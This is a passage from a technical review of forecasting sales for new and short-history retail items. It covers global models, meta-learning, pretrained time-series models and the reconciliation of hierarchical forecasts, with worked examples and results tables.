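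On five of the data sets, Iyer and Dabbeeru removed a fifth of the items from training. The trained models then forecast those items' later sales from their recent sales. The table gives scaled errors (RMSSE, weighted by each series' share of sales), with the increase over the same kind of model trained on all items in brackets.

| Data set | Learned-state model | LightGBM with labels | LightGBM without labels |
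|---|---|---|---|
| Dominick's cheese | 0.678 (0.011) | 0.731 (0.058) | 0.732 (0.002) |
| Dominick's snacks | 0.626 (0.012) | 0.753 (0.162) | 0.663 (0.013) |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 0.546 (0.008) | 0.843 (0.311) | 0.603 (0.061) |
| M5 | 0.862 (0.040) | 0.918 (0.083) | 0.851 (0.009) |
| Favorita | 0.709 (0.010) | 0.899 (0.171) | 0.797 (0.043) |

LightGBM with labels lost up to 0.311, and its forecasts for the missing items added up to only 66 to 93 per cent of actual sales. LightGBM without labels lost at most 0.061, and the learned-state model lost at most 0.040. Labels therefore accounted for most of what LightGBM lost. Even without labels, LightGBM was clearly less accurate than the learned-state model on four of the five data sets, with no clear difference on the fifth, M5.

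The loss can shrink without any improvement in forecasts for missing items. On the cheese data, removing the labels cut LightGBM's loss from 0.058 to 0.002 but left its error on the missing items unchanged at about 0.73. The loss shrank only because the error on items in the training data rose from 0.673 to 0.730. Labels improved accuracy on known items in all five data sets. A retailer using LightGBM could therefore forecast items in the training data with a version that uses labels, and forecast newer items with a version that doesn't until the next retraining.

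The items in this test were existing products with recent sales rather than new ones, and Iyer and Dabbeeru did not test launches with no sales at all. They also did not compare the learned-state model with the same network without the step that moves the state forward, so we cannot tell from the results which part of the design helped.

### Lines with less than 26 weeks of sales

A separate comparison on all nine data sets looked at lines first sold less than 26 weeks before the forecast. These made up 11 to 21 per cent of the series at Dominick's and under 2 per cent elsewhere. The learned-state model's error, averaged over all levels from single items to the chain total, was lower than LightGBM's on seven data sets, including Favorita (0.539 against 0.667) and M5 (0.866 against 1.024). For individual items in individual shops, the model was clearly more accurate on six data sets, clearly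 less accurate on one (frozen entrees), and not clearly different on two.

Iyer and Dabbeeru specified a rule in advance that used the learned-state model for every young item and the average of the two models' forecasts for everything else. Compared with using the average for all items, the rule gave about the same overall accuracy on eight data sets and was worse on snacks, where the error rose from 0.790 to 0.855. For items missing from training, however, the learned-state model alone beat the average on all five data sets tested. A young item that is already in the training data therefore doesn't need a special model, but an item added since the last training run may.

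These results cover a narrow range of retailers. Six of the nine data sets come from Dominick's. Iyer and Dabbeeru chose four of those six because the learned-state model had done badly on them in an early trial. None of the data sets includes stock levels, so some young items may have sold little because they were out of stock.

### Meta-learning

Ordinary training optimizes parameters to work well on average across the training series. A new item instead needs what Zhou and colleagues describe as adaptation, where the model starts from patterns learned on other products and adjusts as the item's own sales arrive. Meta-learning trains a model specifically to adjust well.

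Janssens and colleagues applied this idea to time series in October 2026 with Temporal Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (TMAML). It builds on MAML, a 2017 method by Finn, Abbeel and Levine for finding starting parameters that a neural network can adapt to a new task in a few steps. In TMAML, each task is one series with a short history.

Suppose the horizon is 28 days and the item has two windows of history, or 56 days. TMAML takes 84 consecutive days from a training series and makes two examples from them:

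- The support example uses days 1 to 28 to predict days 29 to 56.
- The query example uses days 1 to 56 to predict days 57 to 84.

The support example imitates what a forecaster can do on day 56, when days 57 to 84 are still in the future: practise on the latest known window. Training then has two levels. The inner update copies the shared parameters $\theta$ to $\theta_i$ for item $i$, and adjusts the copy to reduce the error on the support example:

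$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{support}}(\theta_i)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Janssens and colleagues take ten such steps. The outer update then changes the shared parameters according to how well the adjusted copies do on the query examples of $B$ items:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla L_{\text{query}}(\theta_i)$$

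For example, a model might have one parameter, its forecast of weekly sales, with a shared value of 4. The loss is the squared error, and there is one item and one inner step. The item's support target is 1, so the gradient is 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, and a step of size 0.25 moves the item's copy of the parameter from 4 to 2.5. Its query target is 2, so the gradient at 2.5 is 2 × (2.5 − 2) = 1. With $\beta$ = 0.1, this gradient moves the shared value from 4 to 3.9.

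Changing the shared value by 1 changes the adjusted copy by only 0.5. An exact calculation would correct for this and give 3.95, but TMAML leaves out the correction to save computing time. The adjusted value of 2.5 is halfway between the shared value and the item's own sales, so the inner update resembles partial pooling, with the shared parameters in place of the prior.

When a new item has no history, the model uses only static covariates and facts known in advance, such as the calendar, and makes no inner update. After one window of history, the inner update trains the model to predict that window without any history, and the model then forecasts the second. After two, the inner update trains it to predict the second using the first, and so on up to $K$ windows. Janssens and colleagues trained a separate model for each length of history.

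### TMAML's results

They compared a TFT trained with TMAML against the same network with ordinary training, which could also take ten adjustment steps on each new series, and against a simple baseline of past quantiles. The baseline pools the values in the item's available history and uses their quantiles as the forecast for every future period. If the item has no history, the baseline uses the values of all the training series.

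The data came from one Favorita shop, M5 sales in California, and hourly electricity use. The counts below are of comparisons on quantile loss (WQL), with one comparison for each length of history. A tie means no statistically significant difference.

| | Favorita | M5 | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training series | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Test series | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Windows of history | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 7 |
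| TMAML against ordinary training | 4 wins | 3 wins, 1 tie | 4 wins, 3 ties, 1 loss |
| TMAML against past quantiles | 1 tie, 3 losses | 2 wins, 2 ties | 7 ties, 1 loss |

TMAML did better than ordinary training in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in one. On Favorita, its loss was 25 to 41 per cent lower than with ordinary training. Compared with past quantiles, TMAML did better in only two comparisons, by 7.4 and 1.3 per cent, did worse in four and tied in ten.

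Meta-learning cannot explain all 11 wins. Three are for zero windows of history, where there is no inner update and both methods train the network to predict the same kind of target from the same inputs. Those three wins must come from other settings, such as the number of examples in each training step, or from chance, since Janssens and colleagues trained each model only once. The eight wins with some history are better evidence for meta-learning, though the other settings differed in those cases too.

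TMAML did better on calibration, which measures whether, for example, sales fall at or below the predicted 0.9 quantile 90 per cent of the time. It was better calibrated than past quantiles on M5 and, once there was some history, on Favorita, and about equally calibrated on electricity. A shop that sets its safety stock from a quantile might value better calibration even where the overall loss is no lower.

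### Complex models on short histories

The electricity result is the most surprising, because the baseline gives the same forecast for 3 a.m. as for 6 p.m., and a neural network that had learned the daily cycle should have beaten it easily. A likely explanation is that the baseline gets each customer's level from their own data, while the network had to infer it. Janssens and colleagues did not scale the series individually, because short histories give unreliable averages, and they acknowledge that the network therefore had to learn level and pattern together. The only static covariate in the electricity data was a label, which they had shrunk to a single number so that the network could not memorise individual series. The network therefore had nothing useful to distinguish one new customer from another before the first reading.

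The training sets were also tiny, with 20 or 50 series each. Janssens and colleagues kept them small on purpose, to imitate a shortage of data, but used 500 further series from each retailer and 85 electricity customers to choose settings and decide when to stop training. A forecaster who had all 550 series from a retailer would normally train on most of them. Iyer and Dabbeeru's M5 models had more than 24,000 series left after a fifth of the items were removed, and Salinas and colleagues' largest data set had 534,884. TMAML's results therefore show that a complex network can fail to beat a simple rule when it has so few series to learn from, but not that it would fail with a large retailer's full panel.

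Adding unrelated series to a small panel does not reliably improve forecasts. When Iyer and Dabbeeru added other product categories or another retailer's data to the training set, the overall error never fell by more than 0.003, and it rose by as much as 0.143 for the learned-state model and 0.215 for LightGBM. That test covered known items, and new items might benefit more, but the added series clearly need to resemble the target series.

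A forecaster with a small panel can also combine the two approaches, estimating the level from the item's own sales pooled with those of its group, and the pattern around that level from a global model trained on scaled series. Past quantiles take almost no computation, so the forecaster can compare the global model against them at each length of history and keep using them until the global model does better.

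## Using pretrained forecasting models on short histories

A forecaster whose panel is too small to train a global model can use one that somebody else has already trained. A time-series foundation model is a large neural network that its developers have trained on series from many fields. It forecasts a new series from that series' own history, with no change to its parameters. Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, has about 330 million parameters. Its training data contained more than a trillion values, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series, according to Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*

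*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-shot forecast as one made for unseen data without further training or adaptation. The "zero" refers to the amount of training on the new data, not the length of the history. *RAID* (2026) points out that such models still need a window of past observations, so they fail when a series has none.

### Three weeks of sales as the only input

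The history given to a pretrained model is called its context. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) cites theoretical work that compares how a model uses its context to Bayesian inference, where training supplies a prior and the context updates it. That prior comes from data on web traffic, electricity and many other subjects, so it is far vaguer than one estimated from similar series, such as those for other kettles.

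The way these models handle scale makes the problem worse. Amazon's Chronos-2 converts each value of a series to

$$\tilde{y}_t=\sinh^{-1}\left(\frac{y_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the series' own history, and the function $\sinh^{-1}$ reduces the influence of extreme values. The new kettle that sold 2, 0 and 1 units has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so the network receives 1.03, −1.03 and 0. A website with 200, 0 and 100 visits would give it exactly the same numbers.

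The program converts the network's output back to units with the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the level of the forecast depends heavily on those three weeks. Comparable kettles sell 4 a week, and to forecast that, the network would have to output 2.01, about twice the largest value it received. With no sales at all, there is no $\mu$ or $\sigma$ to use.

Forecasters can add information in the form of static covariates, related series or an artificial history.

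### Static covariates

Janssens and colleagues note that most pretrained models have no input for static covariates. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on a new family of pretrained models, leaves static covariates to future work.

Chronos-2 accepts categories as covariates, but it standardizes each covariate over its own history. A category that never changes, such as product type, always equals its mean, so it becomes zero for both kettles and toasters. The category is still useful for deciding which series to supply together.

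### Related series and group attention

Chronos-2 can forecast several series jointly. The forecaster gives each series a group number, and the network shares information only between series with the same number. It works as follows:

1. The program standardizes each series separately and cuts it into patches, which are blocks of consecutive periods. The periods to be forecast form patches too, left blank except for covariates known in advance, such as planned promotions.
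2. The network turns each patch into an embedding.
3. In a time-attention layer, each patch's embedding takes in information from the other patches of the same series.
4. In a group-attention layer, each embedding takes in information from the other series in its group, at the same patch position.
5. The network alternates these two kinds of layer, then produces 21 quantiles for each future period.
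6. The program converts the quantiles back to units using each series' own mean and standard deviation.

Attention is a weighted average whose weights depend on the data. From each embedding, the network computes three lists of numbers, $q$, $k$ and $v$. For series $i$ in group $g_i$, the group-attention layer calculates

$$\sum_{j:\,g_j=g_i} a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l:\,g_l=g_i}e^{q_i\cdot k_l}}$$

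Suppose the new kettle's score $q_i\cdot k_j$ is 1 with itself, 2 with an established kettle and 0 with a toaster. The weights are then 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, so most of the information comes from the established kettle.

This design works better for seasonal patterns than for levels. The program standardizes each series separately, so the network isn't given the information that other kettles sell 4 a week. A forecaster can correct the level afterwards. Partial pooling estimated the new kettle's sales at 2.2 a week, while its own average was 1, so the forecaster could multiply the forecasts by 2.2.

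Group attention also compares series at the same patch position, so series that end on the same date are compared on the same calendar dates. To compare them by time since launch instead, the forecaster could shift an analogue's history so that its launch week lines up with the new series' launch week. The analogue's later weeks have already happened, so the shifted history could be entered as a covariate known in advance.

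Ansari and colleagues compared joint forecasts with separate ones on three collections of test data. They chart the gains and call them "especially strong" on Chronos Benchmark II, a set of 27 forecasting tasks. With joint forecasting, Chronos-2's quantile loss on that benchmark was 46.6 per cent below that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The next best model, TimesFM-2.5, had a loss 42.4 per cent below the naive forecast's, but the gap between the two models also reflects differences other than joint forecasting.

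The test does not isolate short histories. In most of the 27 tasks, the series average fewer than 300 periods, but 300 weeks is nearly six years. Ansari and colleagues did not break the gains down by length of history, and they mention cold starts only as a possible use.

Meyer and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a test in which they randomly deleted three quarters of the context on 12 combinations of dataset and horizon. Chronos-2's loss rose by 27 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for TiRex and 56 per cent for t0-alpha, the smaller of their two models. They attribute part of Chronos-2's advantage to joint forecasting, because the values that remain in one series can make up for those missing from another. A new item is harder to forecast because its few values all come from its launch.

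### Artificial histories for new solar plants

A forecaster can look up a new solar plant's location, size, tilt and local weather. In *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories*, Longarini, Rongoni and colleagues (2026) used these facts to simulate the daily output each plant would have had before it opened, and gave this simulated history to pretrained models as context. They tested the method on 440 existing sites: 300 around Sydney, 100 in Britain, 30 in the United States and 10 in Alice Springs. They held out a full year of real output for each site.

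They made three kinds of forecast. One covered the whole year from the simulated history alone. The other two covered 15 days at a time and extended the context after each forecast, one with the plant's real output and the other with the model's own forecasts. The table gives mean absolute errors in kilowatt-hours a day per kilowatt of capacity, with histories simulated by OPAQUE, the paper's own simulator. Prophet is an older statistical model, fitted once to the simulated history.

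| Model | Uses weather | Whole year, simulated history only | 15 days, own forecasts added | 15 days, real output added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | Yes | 1.006 | 1.007 | 1.007 |
| TabPFN-TS | Yes | 1.016 | 1.025 | 0.514 |
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 1.019 | 0.985 | 0.537 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Yes | 1.056 | 1.063 | 0.599 |
| Moirai 2.0 | No | 1.297 | 1.318 | 1.109 |
| TiRex | No | 1.356 | 1.598 | 1.061 |

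In the year-long forecasts, the four models that used weather had errors within 0.05 of one another. The three pretrained models among them had errors 1.8 to 2 times as large as with real output. Comparing the two 15-day columns is fairer because the horizon is the same, and the ratios are nearly the same. Without real output, TabPFN-TS did no better than Chronos-2, even though it also received static facts about each plant. The simulated history already reflected those facts.

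The paper calls the year-long forecasts "zero-context", but every run started from a simulated history. The study includes no runs without one for comparison, so it can't show how much of the gap the simulated histories closed.

The simulator was also more accurate than the models that used its output. When Longarini and colleagues compared OPAQUE with real output over the test year, its average error across all 440 sites was about 0.89. PVGIS, a European Commission tool they used as an alternative, had an error of about 0.77, while the best pretrained model with a PVGIS history had an error of 0.907. A plant operator would therefore do better to forecast with the simulator's output until real readings arrive, then switch to a pretrained model. The study doesn't show how soon to switch, because the models' errors with real output are averages over a year in which the record kept growing.

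All these errors are lower than they would be in practice, because the simulators and the models that used weather received the actual weather for the forecast period. The choice of simulator mattered in the year-long forecasts, where PVGIS histories cut the errors of the three leading pretrained models by 9 to 11 per cent. Longarini and colleagues conclude that the choice hardly matters, but that is true only once real output is available.

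A shop has no physical simulator for kettles. The closest equivalent is a predecessor's sales, rescaled for the new item.

### Accuracy as the context grows

Ebrahim and colleagues forecast the last 18 months of 1,000 monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition, using only the most recent part of each history. The table gives scaled errors, which are mean absolute errors divided by the error of a seasonal naive forecast on the full history. The "standard combination" averages forecasts from three methods fitted to each series separately: exponential smoothing, ARIMA (which forecasts from past values and past errors) and Theta (which combines a trend line with smoothing).

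| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Full history (median 281) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Standard combination | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| ARIMA alone | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

Most of the improvement comes early. TimesFM-3's error fell by 8 per cent between 24 and 48 months, by 2 per cent between 48 and 96, and by just over 1 per cent after that. TiRex's error was 6 per cent below the standard combination's at 24 months, but this advantage had gone by 48 months. Ebrahim and colleagues did not test whether the 24-month difference was significant.

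The number of seasonal cycles in the context seems to matter more than the number of observations. Meyer and colleagues limited t0-alpha's context to between 64 and 8,192 values on the same 12 combinations of dataset and horizon. Its quantile loss was within 5 per cent of the full-context loss with at least 1,024 values, and within 1 per cent with at least 4,096. With 64 values, the loss rose by 42 per cent on hourly series but only 3.7 per cent on daily and slower ones. Sixty-four hourly values cover fewer than three daily cycles, while 64 daily values cover nine weekly cycles.

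Longer histories also improved forecasts of hourly demand on the Polish power grid. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, forecast demand 24 hours ahead. Chronos-2's percentage error fell from 6.7 with five days of context to 4.4 with 26 days. Its uncertainty estimates improved too. The share of outcomes within its 80 per cent range differed from 80 per cent by 17 percentage points with five days of context and by 4 points with 26 days.

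More context can also make forecasts worse. On a traffic series recorded every second, Michael and colleagues found that TimesFM's error fell from 36 to 21 per cent as the context grew from 180 to 1,260 values, then rose to 22.5 per cent at 2,460. On a series of Covid deaths, t0-alpha did 22 per cent better with the last 64 days than with all 182, probably because the early pandemic was a poor guide to what followed.

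All these experiments used shortened records of established series. They show how a model performs with few observations, but the observations did not come from a launch.

### Test data seen in pretraining

A pretrained model may have learned from the data that researchers later use to test it, which makes its forecasts look better than they would be on new data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Meyer and others, separate from the work on t0, which examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6 per cent of the datasets were absent from every model's training data, and even a 0.1 per cent overlap between training and test data could change the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) by 8 to 29 points.

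The retail datasets M5 and Favorita, which supply much of the evidence on global models, are both in t0-alpha's training data. The benchmark fev-bench replaces a model's score on any task whose data the model trained on with the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. This lowered t0-alpha's average improvement over seasonal naive from 42.9 to 42.2 per cent. The rule relies on developers declaring what they trained on.

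*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* notes that training a model on related series, or on earlier values of the same series, is not in itself leakage. It becomes a problem if the training data extend past the forecast origin. A model trained on other shops' sales during a heatwave may have learned about the heatwave, even if its training data excluded the test shop's figures.

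Ansari and colleagues trained a version of Chronos-2 only on artificial series. It did slightly worse than the main model on two of the three test collections, so memorized real data probably explains little of the main model's accuracy on those two. It did clearly worse on the third, fev-bench.

In a cleaner test, Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. ARIMA had the lowest average scaled error at 0.540, followed by TiRex and the standard combination at 0.556 and TimesFM-3 at 0.607. The differences between TimesFM-3 and the other three were not significant. Each forecast used 20 years of history, so the test does not show whether the advantage with 24 months of history holds. A shop can do a similar test by using only sales made after the model's release.

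### When a pretrained model is worth choosing

For an item with only a few weeks of sales, a pooled average or a model trained on the panel is the better first choice, because both can use the sales level of similar items. These experiments used contexts of about 24 observations or more, so they provide no evidence for using a pretrained model on fewer.

Slow-selling items are a poor use for pretrained models, even with a longer history. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated items with a 30 per cent chance of demand in each period and an average order of 5 units, and gave the models 24 to 200 periods of history. Using the quantiles of past demand as the forecast gave a slightly lower quantile loss than TimesFM-3 at every length (0.282 to 0.314, against 0.288 to 0.325). TimesFM-3's point forecast is a median, which is close to zero for such items even though demand averages 1.5 units a period,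 so a shop that ordered from it would keep running out of stock. The simulated demand had no trend or seasonality, which favours the simpler method.

Pretrained models help most when a series has a regular pattern and about two seasonal cycles of history, because automatic statistical methods rarely fit a seasonal pattern to so little data. On simulated monthly series with 24 observations, which no model could have encountered in training, exponential smoothing had a scaled error of 3.03, compared with 1.15 for TimesFM-3. But seasonal naive scored 1.14, so it is worth trying first. With four or more cycles of another simulated seasonal process, ARIMA was 21 to 24 per cent more accurate than TimesFM-3.

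There is less evidence on how pretrained models compare with models trained on the panel. Ansari and colleagues did not test panel-trained models, citing earlier studies in which pretrained models did as well or better on average, but those averages do not show results for new items separately. A pretrained model is most attractive when the panel has only a few dozen series.

Long-horizon forecasts need particular care for items whose launch growth has ended. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series that grew and then levelled off at a value near 200, and used 200 observations to forecast the next 48 periods. The series stayed level, but by the last period the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3 and 146 for Chronos-2. Repeating the last observed value was far more accurate.

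Licensing may also settle the matter, since Google allows only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3's parameters.

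## Keeping totals consistent when items enter and leave

A shop needs forecasts at several levels, because buyers order individual items while managers plan shelf space and budgets for whole categories. The product hierarchy defines how items add up to categories, shops and totals. It involves only addition, unlike the hierarchical Bayesian models used for partial pooling. Forecasts are coherent if they add up the same way sales do, but forecasts made separately for each level seldom are.

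A hypothetical chain of shops sold 1,000 blenders last month: 560 of blender A, 340 of B and 100 of C. It has since withdrawn C and launched D. The item forecasts for next month are 500 for A, 300 for B, 0 for C and 150 for D, which add up to 950. A separate forecast based on the category's sales history is 1,000, which leaves a gap of 50.

### How a category stays stable while its items change

Most people who want a blender will buy one of those on the shelf. A launch or withdrawal therefore moves many sales from one item to another without changing the category total. Suppose the item forecasts rest on these assumptions:

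| | A | B | C | D | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's sales | 560 | 340 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Customers switching to D | −60 | −40 | – | +100 | 0 |
| Extra customers attracted by D | – | – | – | +50 | +50 |
| Sales lost by withdrawing C | – | – | −100 | – | −100 |
| Item forecasts | 500 | 300 | 0 | 150 | 950 |

The last adjustment is too large if half of C's customers buy another blender instead. Those 50 sales would bring the category back to 1,000. The category's own history contains the net effect of many earlier launches and withdrawals, so a forecast based on it can allow for such sales without estimating who switches to what.

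To divide the 50 sales between the other blenders, the forecaster needs a model of substitution. Garg, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Demand Transfer Estimation at Scale via Restricted Logit Modeling*, describe one that they developed at Walmart. The share of item $i$'s demand that moves to item $j$ when $i$ leaves the shelf is

$$(1-n_i)\,\frac{v_j}{\sum_{k} v_k}$$

where $n_i$ is the share of $i$'s customers who would buy nothing instead, $v_j$ measures how attractive item $j$ is, and the sum covers the available substitutes for $i$. If $n_i$ is 0.5 and attractiveness is proportional to the item forecasts, A gains 26.3 of C's 100 sales, B gains 15.8 and D gains 7.9.

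Garg and colleagues estimate attractiveness from past sales and stock records. They treat two items as substitutes if the same customers tend to buy both but seldom in the same basket, which excludes pairs such as bread and butter. New items have too few purchases for this test, so they compare their descriptions, brands and prices with those of other items.

In a two-month test covering 50 categories, adjusting for these transfers reduced the weighted percentage error at four of five locations, in one case from 18 to 7 per cent. At the fifth, it rose from 2 to 3 per cent. Nobody can observe which item a customer originally wanted, so the lower errors are only indirect evidence that the estimated transfers are right. The formula divides C's customers among the substitutes according to their popularity, even if C was cheap and its customers would mostly choose the cheapest remaining blender.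 If the forecast for D already uses C's history, the forecaster should not add transfers from C as well.

A launch can greatly affect sales of older items. Bekal and Bari (2021), in *An XGBoost-Based Forecasting Framework for Product Cannibalization*, forecast sales of existing devices at the phone company T-Mobile after new ones had launched. They trained a tree model to make its item forecasts add up to the category total. Accuracy, measured as 100 per cent minus the weighted percentage error, rose from 38.65 to 67.09 per cent in one category and from 6.70 to 52.90 per cent in another, with a smaller gain in the third. However, they assumed the category total was already known, so a forecaster who also has to predict the total should expect less improvement.

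*Poisson-MNL Bandit* (2026) points out that a launch can raise the total sales of the older items if the new product attracts enough extra customers. A retailer could measure such effects by trying different product ranges, but *The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization* (2026) explains that rearranging the shelves of physical shops is slow and costly.

### Bottom-up and top-down forecasts

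A bottom-up forecast adds up the item forecasts to get 950 blenders. It leaves C at zero and D at 150, but the total omits customers who switch from C to other blenders. The total omits more sales at longer horizons, because the list contains only items the shop already knows about. If 5 per cent of items leave each month, only 54 per cent of today's range will remain after a year. The bottom-up total will shrink accordingly unless the forecaster adds an allowance for future launches.

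Item forecasts can also be accurate by one measure and still give a poor total. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026) compares five models on the 30,490 item-level series of Walmart's M5 data. A neural network called NHITS had the lowest average absolute scaled error, but its forecasts added up to only 70 per cent of actual sales. It was trained to minimise absolute error, which favours median forecasts, and the median is often zero for items that sell slowly. Exponential smoothing had a higher error per item, but its forecasts added up to within about 1 per cent of actual sales.

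A top-down forecast starts from the category's 1,000 and divides it between the items. Last month's shares would wrongly give C 100 blenders and D none. Using each item's share of the new forecasts avoids this. A then gets 1,000 × 500/950 = 526.3, B gets 315.8, C gets 0 and D gets 157.9. These figures match the substitution example because both calculations divide the missing 50 in proportion to the item forecasts. But any error in the category forecast carries over to every item still on sale.

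### Spreading the gap by least squares

Reconciliation treats all the forecasts, including the category's, as uncertain and changes each of them as little as possible until they add up. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the original forecast for item $i$, $\hat{T}$ the original category forecast and $y_i$ the reconciled item forecast. With equal weights, the forecaster minimises

$$\Big(\sum_j y_j-\hat{T}\Big)^2+\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$$

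Setting the derivative with respect to $y_i$ to zero gives

$$y_i-\hat{y}_i=\hat{T}-\sum_j y_j$$

The right-hand side is the same for every item, so every item changes by the same amount, $d$. With $n$ items, the new total is $950+nd$, and the equation becomes $d=1{,}000-(950+nd)$. Therefore

$$d=\frac{50}{n+1}$$

With four items, $d$ is 10 and the total is 990. Blender C gets a forecast of 10, although the shops no longer sell it. If the forecaster holds C at zero, only three items can change, so $d$ is 50/4 = 12.5 and the total is 950 + 3 × 12.5 = 987.5.

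| Method | A | B | C | D | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 500 | 300 | 0 | 150 | 950 |
| Top-down, last month's shares | 560 | 340 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Top-down, shares of the item forecasts | 526.3 | 315.8 | 0 | 157.9 | 1,000 |
| Equal-weight reconciliation | 510 | 310 | 10 | 160 | 990 |
| The same with C held at zero | 512.5 | 312.5 | 0 | 162.5 | 987.5 |

In a category with hundreds of withdrawn items, this error could put a large part of the forecast on products that nobody can buy, even though it may seem harmless when it involves only ten blenders.

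### Fixing chosen forecasts

*Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for holding some forecasts fixed. The forecaster subtracts the fixed item forecasts from the totals above them, reconciles the remaining series, and puts the fixed forecasts back. For C, the forecaster subtracts zero and leaves C out of the calculation, which gives the 12.5 derived above.

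The fixed forecasts can come from different levels, but they must be able to vary independently. If the chain fixed the category at 1,000, B at 300, C at 0 and D at 150, A would have to be 550, so the chain could not also fix A at 500. The fixed forecasts can also force a remaining forecast below zero. Zhang and colleagues add a constraint that keeps the adjustable forecasts at zero or above, but some combinations of fixed forecasts still lead to negative values elsewhere.

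The test of the method covered 1,905 food items from a Chinese online retailer, many of them new, during eight sales promotions. Forecasts were fixed for the category total, the items with intermittent demand, and the other items with more than a year of history. Forecasts for newer items and subcategories could change. The table gives mean absolute scaled errors with the non-negativity constraint. The variance weights change a forecast more if its errors in past promotions were larger.

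| | Before reconciliation | Variance weights, some fixed | Variance weights, none fixed | Equal weights, some fixed | Equal weights, none fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category total | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.77 | 2.94 | 2.92 |
| Newer items | 2.04 | 1.88 | 1.83 | 4.31 | 2.70 |
| Items with over a year of history | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.08 | 1.48 |
| Intermittent items | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.52 | 0.11 | 15.43 |

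Fixing the forecasts for intermittent items prevented a large loss of accuracy. These items were still on sale, but many had forecasts near zero, so the same problem would arise for a withdrawn item. With equal weights, though, fixing so many forecasts meant that the others had to take the whole adjustment, and the error for newer items more than doubled. A forecaster should therefore fix what is known, such as C's zero, and be more cautious about fixing forecasts that only seem reliable. Fixing the category total also prevented a small improvement in this test.

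### Minimum-trace reconciliation and short histories

Equal weights don't account for some forecasts being more reliable than others. Suppose forecast errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 20 blenders for A and B and 40 for D and the category. Each forecast should then change in proportion to its variance. With C held at zero, the four variances are 400, 400, 1,600 and 1,600, totaling 4,000. A and B each rise by 50 × 400/4,000 = 5. The new item, D, has the least certain forecast of the three and rises by 20, while the category falls by 20 to 980.

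Minimum-trace reconciliation, or MinT, extends this to errors that move together. If $\hat{y}$ lists the original forecasts at every level, the reconciled forecasts are

$$\tilde{y}=S\,(S^{\top}W^{-1}S)^{-1}S^{\top}W^{-1}\hat{y}$$

Here $S$ is a table of zeros and ones that shows which items belong to which totals, and $W$ contains the variances and covariances of the forecast errors. The formula minimizes the "trace", which is the sum of the variances of the reconciled errors. Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, state that this result requires the original forecasts to be unbiased and $W$ to be known. *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) notes that most studies use forecasts based only on each series' own history, which are not generally unbiased.

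The second condition is a particular problem in a changing range. With $p$ series, $W$ contains $p(p+1)/2$ different numbers. The blenders and their category need only 15, but 110 series need 6,105. Forecasters usually estimate them from past errors, and launches and withdrawals distort these estimates in several ways:

- C and D were never on sale together, so no data show how their errors are related.
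- C's past errors give it a positive variance even though its forecast of zero is now certain. If that variance were 400, the calculation above would give C about 4.5 blenders.
- A model can fit D's first few weeks almost perfectly, which makes its forecast seem far too reliable. With an estimated standard deviation of 5 instead of 40, D would rise by only 0.5 blenders instead of 20.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves the estimated covariances towards zero. This makes $W$ more stable but does not correct the variances of C or D. The forecaster can fix C and take D's variance from the errors of earlier launches at the same age. Carrara and colleagues add that treating an estimated $W$ as exact makes the forecast ranges too narrow. Their method, which allows for the uncertainty in $W$, improved the ranges on three tourism datasets with little change to the point forecasts.

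*Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) tests an approach that needs fewer estimates. It applies MinT to one total and its immediate components at a time, and repeats this throughout the hierarchy until the forecasts stop changing. The estimates for each group can use all the dates that its series share.

One of their simulations had 15 series with between 15 and 120 observations. Only 15 dates had data for every series, but the series in the top two levels shared 90 dates. For ARIMA forecasts one step ahead, the iterative method reduced the root mean squared error by 20.3 per cent and ordinary MinT with shrinkage by 19.6 per cent, while bottom-up forecasting increased it by 90.4 per cent. With exponential smoothing, the two MinT methods reduced the error by only about 3 per cent. Unequal lengths alone therefore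 did little harm to MinT, at least in a small hierarchy where no series ended.

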